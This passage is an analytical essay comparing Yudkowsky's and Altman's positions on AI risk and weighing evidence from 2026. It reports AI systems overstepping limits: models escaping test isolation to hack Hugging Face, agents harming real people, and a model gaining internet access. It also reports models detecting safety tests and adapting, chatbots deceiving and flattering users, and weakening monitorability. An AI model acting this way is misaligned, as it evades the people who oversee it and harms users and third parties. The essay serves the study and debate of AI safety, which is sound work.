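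Yudkowsky does not think these mistakes affect his view of intelligence. He had misjudged which method would work and how far it would go. Natural selection is a blind search that produced human minds, so he had no reason to deny that another blind search could do the same with enough computing power. What a much smarter mind could do to people is a separate question, and GPT-4 was not smart enough to provide evidence about it. This partly answers Altman's complaint that the older theory is out of date. Still, Yudkowsky had expected progress to be more abrupt, and if AI keeps improving gradually, people will have more chances to notice trouble than he had allowed for.

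Yudkowsky thought OpenAI was right to keep GPT-4's design secret, unlike many of its critics, who wanted the company to be more open. Fridman suggested that opening the model up would let safety researchers study it while it was still fairly weak. Yudkowsky called open-sourcing a catastrophe and the wrong ideal for technology that its builders don't understand and can't easily control, because the technology goes straight to people who have had no time to make it safe. He would have liked the company to rename itself ClosedAI and sell GPT-4 quietly to businesses, for uses that consumers and investors never see. Altman valued ChatGPT because it let the public get used to AI, but Yudkowsky thought it had brought hype and money into a race. He compared AI systems to machines that spit out gold until they get large enough, and then ignite the atmosphere.

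### Pope's objections

Nine days before the Fridman episode came out, Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who expects alignment to be much easier than Yudkowsky does, published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. He had noticed that optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments, so he set out to address them. Yudkowsky relied on the same arguments with Fridman.

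Pope thinks the analogy between evolution and AI training compares the wrong things. Natural selection shaped genes rather than training individual people. Genes build a brain with certain built-in rewards, and the brain then learns during its own lifetime. Modern people come to like ice cream because they eat it and their brains reward them for it, not because they were trained in the ancestral savannah and then moved to a world with ice cream. Gradient descent resembles this lifetime learning because it acts directly on the network that does the thinking. In lifetime learning, the reward and the resulting desire match rather well, so the lesson for developers is to avoid rewarding an AI for doing things they don't want.

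This weakens the evolutionary argument considerably. Genes control what a person wants very indirectly, while developers can shape an AI's goals much more directly. But Pope's advice works only if the developers can tell what they are rewarding, so it still faces the verifier problem.

Pope also rejects the idea that AI safety needs a computer-security mentality, in which engineers assume that an adversary will find any weakness. He points out that most fields don't work that way, and neither does raising a child, which he thinks is an important parallel to training a model. A model may meet hostile users after its release, but it does not want them to break its safeguards. He adds that AI is not much like rocketry, which Yudkowsky also likes to compare it to. Changing one part of a rocket can destroy it, whereas developers can often swap components of a model and get much the same behaviour.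 These points describe present systems well, but Yudkowsky fears a later system that is itself the adversary, and Pope's parallel with children assumes that it won't be.

Yudkowsky's replies were mostly about Pope's choice of text. He asked Pope for his strongest point, and was surprised that anyone would critique an unscripted talk for a lay audience instead of "AGI Ruin". His complaint about podcasts was fair, but the evolutionary argument is also in "AGI Ruin", and Pope's objection applies there too.

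### Shutting it down

Yudkowsky's article in TIME appeared on 29 March, the day before the Fridman episode. He had not signed the letter calling for a six-month pause because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters, track every advanced chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as methods improved. They would enforce the ban even against countries that had not agreed to it, by bombing a data centre if necessary, and accept some risk of nuclear war. Many people found this last part shocking, but it follows from his premises, because he believed that a superintelligence would kill everyone, while some people would survive a nuclear war.

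This was a change of plan. In "AGI Ruin" he had written that people could not just decide not to build AGI, because chips were everywhere and knowledge kept spreading. The day after the article appeared, he told Patel that he had thought governments were very unlikely to agree, but that friends had kept telling him people outside the technology industry were more open to the idea. He thought a ban would only delay AGI, and he did not expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years. He hoped biologists would find ways to make people more intelligent, so that smarter people could work on the problem. He would have exempted AI that works only on biology and never trains on text from the internet.

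In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the argument as a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book keeps nearly every premise, including the comparison with evolution that Pope had attacked. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said making an AI is a bit like growing an organism, which ends up doing things nobody asked for. If we make such systems smart enough, he said, they will rearrange the world for their own strange purposes, and we will die as a side effect.

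The main addition is evidence from real systems. In 2023 Yudkowsky relied mostly on evolution and thought experiments to argue that training produces unwanted aims. By the time of the book, he and Soares could point to models that had tried to escape in laboratory tests and chatbots that had fed their users' delusions. *Foyle's Shortform* quotes Yudkowsky in another interview describing a chatbot that drives someone crazy and, when a friend tries to help, explains why the friend is a sceptic not worth listening to. He admits that nobody knows whether the model has a real preference for this, but from the outside it defends the state it has produced, as a thermostat keeps a room at one temperature. This modest claim is better supported than anything he told Fridman about the aims of AI, but it falls far short of showing that a system would kill people to achieve its aims.

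As a remedy, the book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that publishing research on more powerful AI methods should be illegal.

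## Where the two part, how commentators judged them, and the evidence since

Short, warm praise for the Altman episode appeared on Twitter within a day of its release. The Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian called it a "fantastic interview" and the investor Raoul Pal found it "profoundly interesting", according to Upcarta, a site that collects people's recommendations. Listeners on LessWrong examined both episodes more closely and had more complaints.

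"What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?" credited Altman with taking Yudkowsky's warnings seriously and admitting that RLHF will not align an AGI. But it also expressed unease that much of the interview sounded like a company trying to look careful while staying ahead of its rivals. Another commentator recalled that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a failed cryptocurrency exchange, had called for regulation in public and admitted in private that he did it for PR. A former chief executive did not want to compare Altman to Bankman-Fried, but said that chief executives learn not to say everything they think.

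Another listener had distrusted OpenAI before the interview and trusted it more afterwards. This listener liked the idea of making mistakes while the stakes are low, and thought it was useful that ChatGPT had got governments' attention. Altman had not named a threshold at which OpenAI would stop, so both listeners had to judge him largely by how he came across.

Yudkowsky's listeners mostly believed he was sincere. One said he has little to gain, because nobody will be around to credit him if he is right, and it will be obvious if he is wrong. Another replied that nobody can prove him wrong in his lifetime, and that his extreme view had brought him influence an ordinary one wouldn't have. Listeners were less happy with the conversation itself. Yudkowsky assumed they already knew a lot, and Fridman changed the subject whenever Yudkowsky seemed about to reach an important point. Several found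 the exchange about the box painful. Not everyone blamed Fridman, though, and one listener said that when people fail to follow an argument, the person making it is often boring them.

Each of these reactions covers one episode, and none compares the two men's answers point by point. The answers differ most on whether people can learn from their mistakes with AI, whether AI can help them do so, and whether releasing it early gives them more time or less.

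### Whether trial and error can work

Altman's plan to have fewer situations that people must get right the first time met the objection that only zero is few enough. If there are n independent situations, and each has a chance p of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

The figures below are only examples.

| Situations | Chance of disaster in each | Chance of at least one disaster |
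|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 33% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% |

The objection is correct, but going from 33% to 10% would still be a large improvement. Practice might also make each situation safer, which in this example helps as much as removing fifteen of them. These figures assume that the situations are independent, and if a single hidden flaw determines the outcome in all of them, twenty situations are no riskier than one.

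Yudkowsky's position is closest to the last row. He thinks that with anything like present methods, people will almost certainly fail the first time they run an AI that could overpower them. If so, avoiding other dangerous situations makes little difference, and the useful question is whether experience with weaker systems can lower the 90%.

AI developers got some of that experience in 2026. In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 20 September, another research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October.

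OpenAI described its new precautions in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, gives a detailed account of them and of the September case. Automatic monitoring detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI has since added two independent barriers, and it can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

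OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. At the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, agents in a hacking test acted against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began watching tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It had resumed most of its testing by October.

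Altman can fairly cite these cases, in which systems misbehaved and people noticed, survived and changed how they worked. But the failures happened in testing, and OpenAI's worst ones involved models the public had never used. They show that developers learn by building imperfect systems, but they don't support his further claim that developers need the public to find the faults.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, gave evidence on both sides of that in Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, a podcast interview from August 2026. He said that if a company calls its model honest when it isn't, users will find out within 48 hours, but they may not mind. He described OpenAI's o3 as a habitual liar that people used anyway because it was the best reasoning model available. GPT-4o flattered its users absurdly, and some of them still demand it back. So the public does find faults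 that OpenAI's staff might miss, but the company doesn't reliably lose customers over them.

Mowshowitz was horrified by the July incident and grateful for it. It would have been easy to prevent, because the test environment had a route to the internet and nobody checked on it for a week. He connected it with a rule he attributes to Yudkowsky, that plans fail earlier and more stupidly than in anyone's story about them. This is good news for trial and error, since early, stupid failures are the ones people survive. But he warned that everyone could now blame the incompetence and ignore the rest. To him, the models' attempt to break in mattered much more than how far they got.

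He did not think they had set out to defy anyone. He said that the model would have answered correctly within seconds if someone had asked it whether the attack served its users, but that it never checked this itself. This fits Yudkowsky's claim that a model can know what people want without being guided by it. It does not show that the model had a lasting aim of its own, and a system that only fails to check may be much easier to fix than one with such an aim.

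Learning from tests also requires the model to behave in a test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI admits that its newer models often notice when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A model that notices may give the answer the testers hope for. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. A model can suspect a test and still behave the same way, but testers can no longer assume that good behaviour would continue if the model thought the situation was real.

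This makes it harder to interpret the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's tests caught a model that behaved badly, which is somewhat reassuring, but they would not necessarily catch one that behaved badly only when it detected no sign of a test. *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), from the newsletter Moveable Feed, distinguishes a model that gives a poor answer, which better data and user feedback can fix, from one that hides what it is doing. Altman's example in 2023 was ChatGPT's bias, a fault that anyone could see.

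OpenAI has moved some way towards Yudkowsky. In its November document, the company concedes that, given the current state of research, it can't rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so during training it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. In September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called for a structured argument about safety before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It doubted that it could make such arguments as rigorous as those in aviation, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings something new, lessons from the level below may not be enough.

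Some dangers also give less warning than others. Mowshowitz contrasted hacking, where attackers succeed against weak targets before strong ones, with biological weapons, where a new disease either can sustain a pandemic or can't. Trial and error is therefore a much better way to deal with hacking than with biological weapons.

Altman's case would be much stronger if developers recorded predictions of how each new model would behave when it believed nobody was watching, and outsiders confirmed that the predictions were right for several generations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, is a start. It brings in four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to evaluate the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards. A model that passed every test and then did serious harm at its first real opportunity would be strong evidence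 for Yudkowsky, but nobody can safely test his full claim, which concerns a system that could kill everyone.

### Whether weaker AI can help align stronger AI

Some listeners disputed Yudkowsky's verifier argument, saying that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Another listener replied that a proposal for aligning an AI is far harder to check than a sum, and that people would have to separate sound ideas from merely plausible ones even if no model was trying to deceive them. This listener expected weak AI to produce patches good enough to satisfy politicians and the public.

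Mathematics shows how well checking can work. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it rejects a mistaken proof however convincing it looks. OpenAI also had 10,000 agents work together to try to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. People can't follow what that many agents are doing, but they don't need to if a program can check the finished proof.

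People still have to make sure the formal statement matches the problem they care about. They can usually do this in mathematics but can't yet in alignment, because nobody knows how to write "this system will do what people intend" as a statement Lean could check.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, since models improve fastest where the verifier is hardest to fool. But models also learn less from vague feedback, so a model could be worse at open-ended work without deceiving anyone.

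A lot of safety work is easier to check than an overall plan for alignment. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its isolated training environment, and it can check whether any of them reached the internet. OpenAI also uses agents to look for misbehaviour. AISI says it is typical for one frontier model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Altman can therefore say that AI is already helping to control AI.

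The results are easier to trust when the helper finds a hole in the barrier, because people can then see where it is. If it reports no hole, it may have missed one or concealed it. Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

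Perfect checking might not be enough either. Nathan Labenz, the host of Cognitive Revolution, told Mowshowitz that the researcher David Dalrymple had cut his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from around 70% to under 5%. Dalrymple thinks that training a model on written principles makes it good, that very heavy training on automatically checked tasks makes it bad, and that customers will push developers towards training on principles. If he is right, the training best suited to mathematics may be bad for a model's character even when it rewards only correct answers.

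Mowshowitz also puts a lot of hope in written principles, but said that Anthropic's Claude, which is built with them, had failures too. He doubted that every developer would adopt the better method just because it was better. He also argued that even a 95% chance of alignment would leave more than a 5% chance of doom, because people might still lose control of the world to obedient superintelligences competing for resources on behalf of different owners.

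Researchers could test part of this dispute now. They could give one model a hidden harmful goal, ask a second model to propose fixes, and have people who don't know which fixes work choose among them. In some trials, the second model would be trained to mislead these people. If people kept choosing fixes that worked, Yudkowsky's argument would be much weaker, at least for models as capable as the second one. If they kept choosing persuasive fixes that failed, Altman could rely on AI only for the parts of the alignment problem that have a clear test.

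### Whether early release buys time or uses it up

Altman said that early release gives the world time to adapt. The LessWrong commentator thought this contradicted what OpenAI had done, since it released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT when it could have waited two or three years. The commentator guessed that Altman would blame competition from less careful companies. That may be a good reason to hurry, but it would mean OpenAI is setting its schedule by what competitors do rather than by how fast society can adapt.

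AI now does part of the research that makes AI better, which could shorten the schedule further. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent always ran the experiments, so the test measured how well the model chose what to try. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

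Doubling every three months means a sixteenfold increase in a year. This does not mean AI research as a whole goes sixteen times faster, because choosing experiments is only one part of the work, and laboratories still need chips and time to run them. Even so, if lawmakers took two years to write a law, eight doublings would happen before they finished.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Altman's policy looks fairly sensible on their view, because slow institutions need an early start and can learn only from systems they have seen. They want to reform these institutions and make society more resilient.

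Their argument works best for effects that depend on people adopting AI. For example, a hospital has to change how it works before a better model helps its patients. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI models didn't depend on adoption, and neither would the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes.

Mowshowitz fears the speed of AI research more than they do, yet he thinks delaying public releases is the wrong remedy. Delays might not slow development at all, and they would leave companies using models that nobody outside could see. He worries most about a private cycle in which each model trains the next, with the time between them shrinking from a month to a week. He would restrict training runs and the computing power available to unreleased models. He suggested limiting how much a company could use a model before putting it through a release process, which would give the world a chance to react.

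This is a better argument for release than the one Altman gave Fridman, but it holds only if there are also limits on what companies do in private. Yudkowsky would put the limits first and give up the releases.

Altman has moved closer to accepting limits. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he raised a possible voluntary pause, coordinated with rival laboratories, at a staff meeting in September 2026. OpenAI has also promised to push for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop", and quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for "extreme caution". Its method is still recognisably Altman's, though, as in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* it asks governments to agree on safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as AI improves.

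That can work only if each round of learning ends before a much more capable system arrives. OpenAI's models broke out in July, and the company published its full account of the new precautions on 18 November, more than four months later. At the rate Jaffe and Sherburn measured, AI's efficiency at choosing experiments would have more than doubled in that time. Early release will have given companies and governments more time if they begin to finish their repairs before the next big jump in capability, but if the jumps keep coming first, Altman's critics will have been right that it left less.
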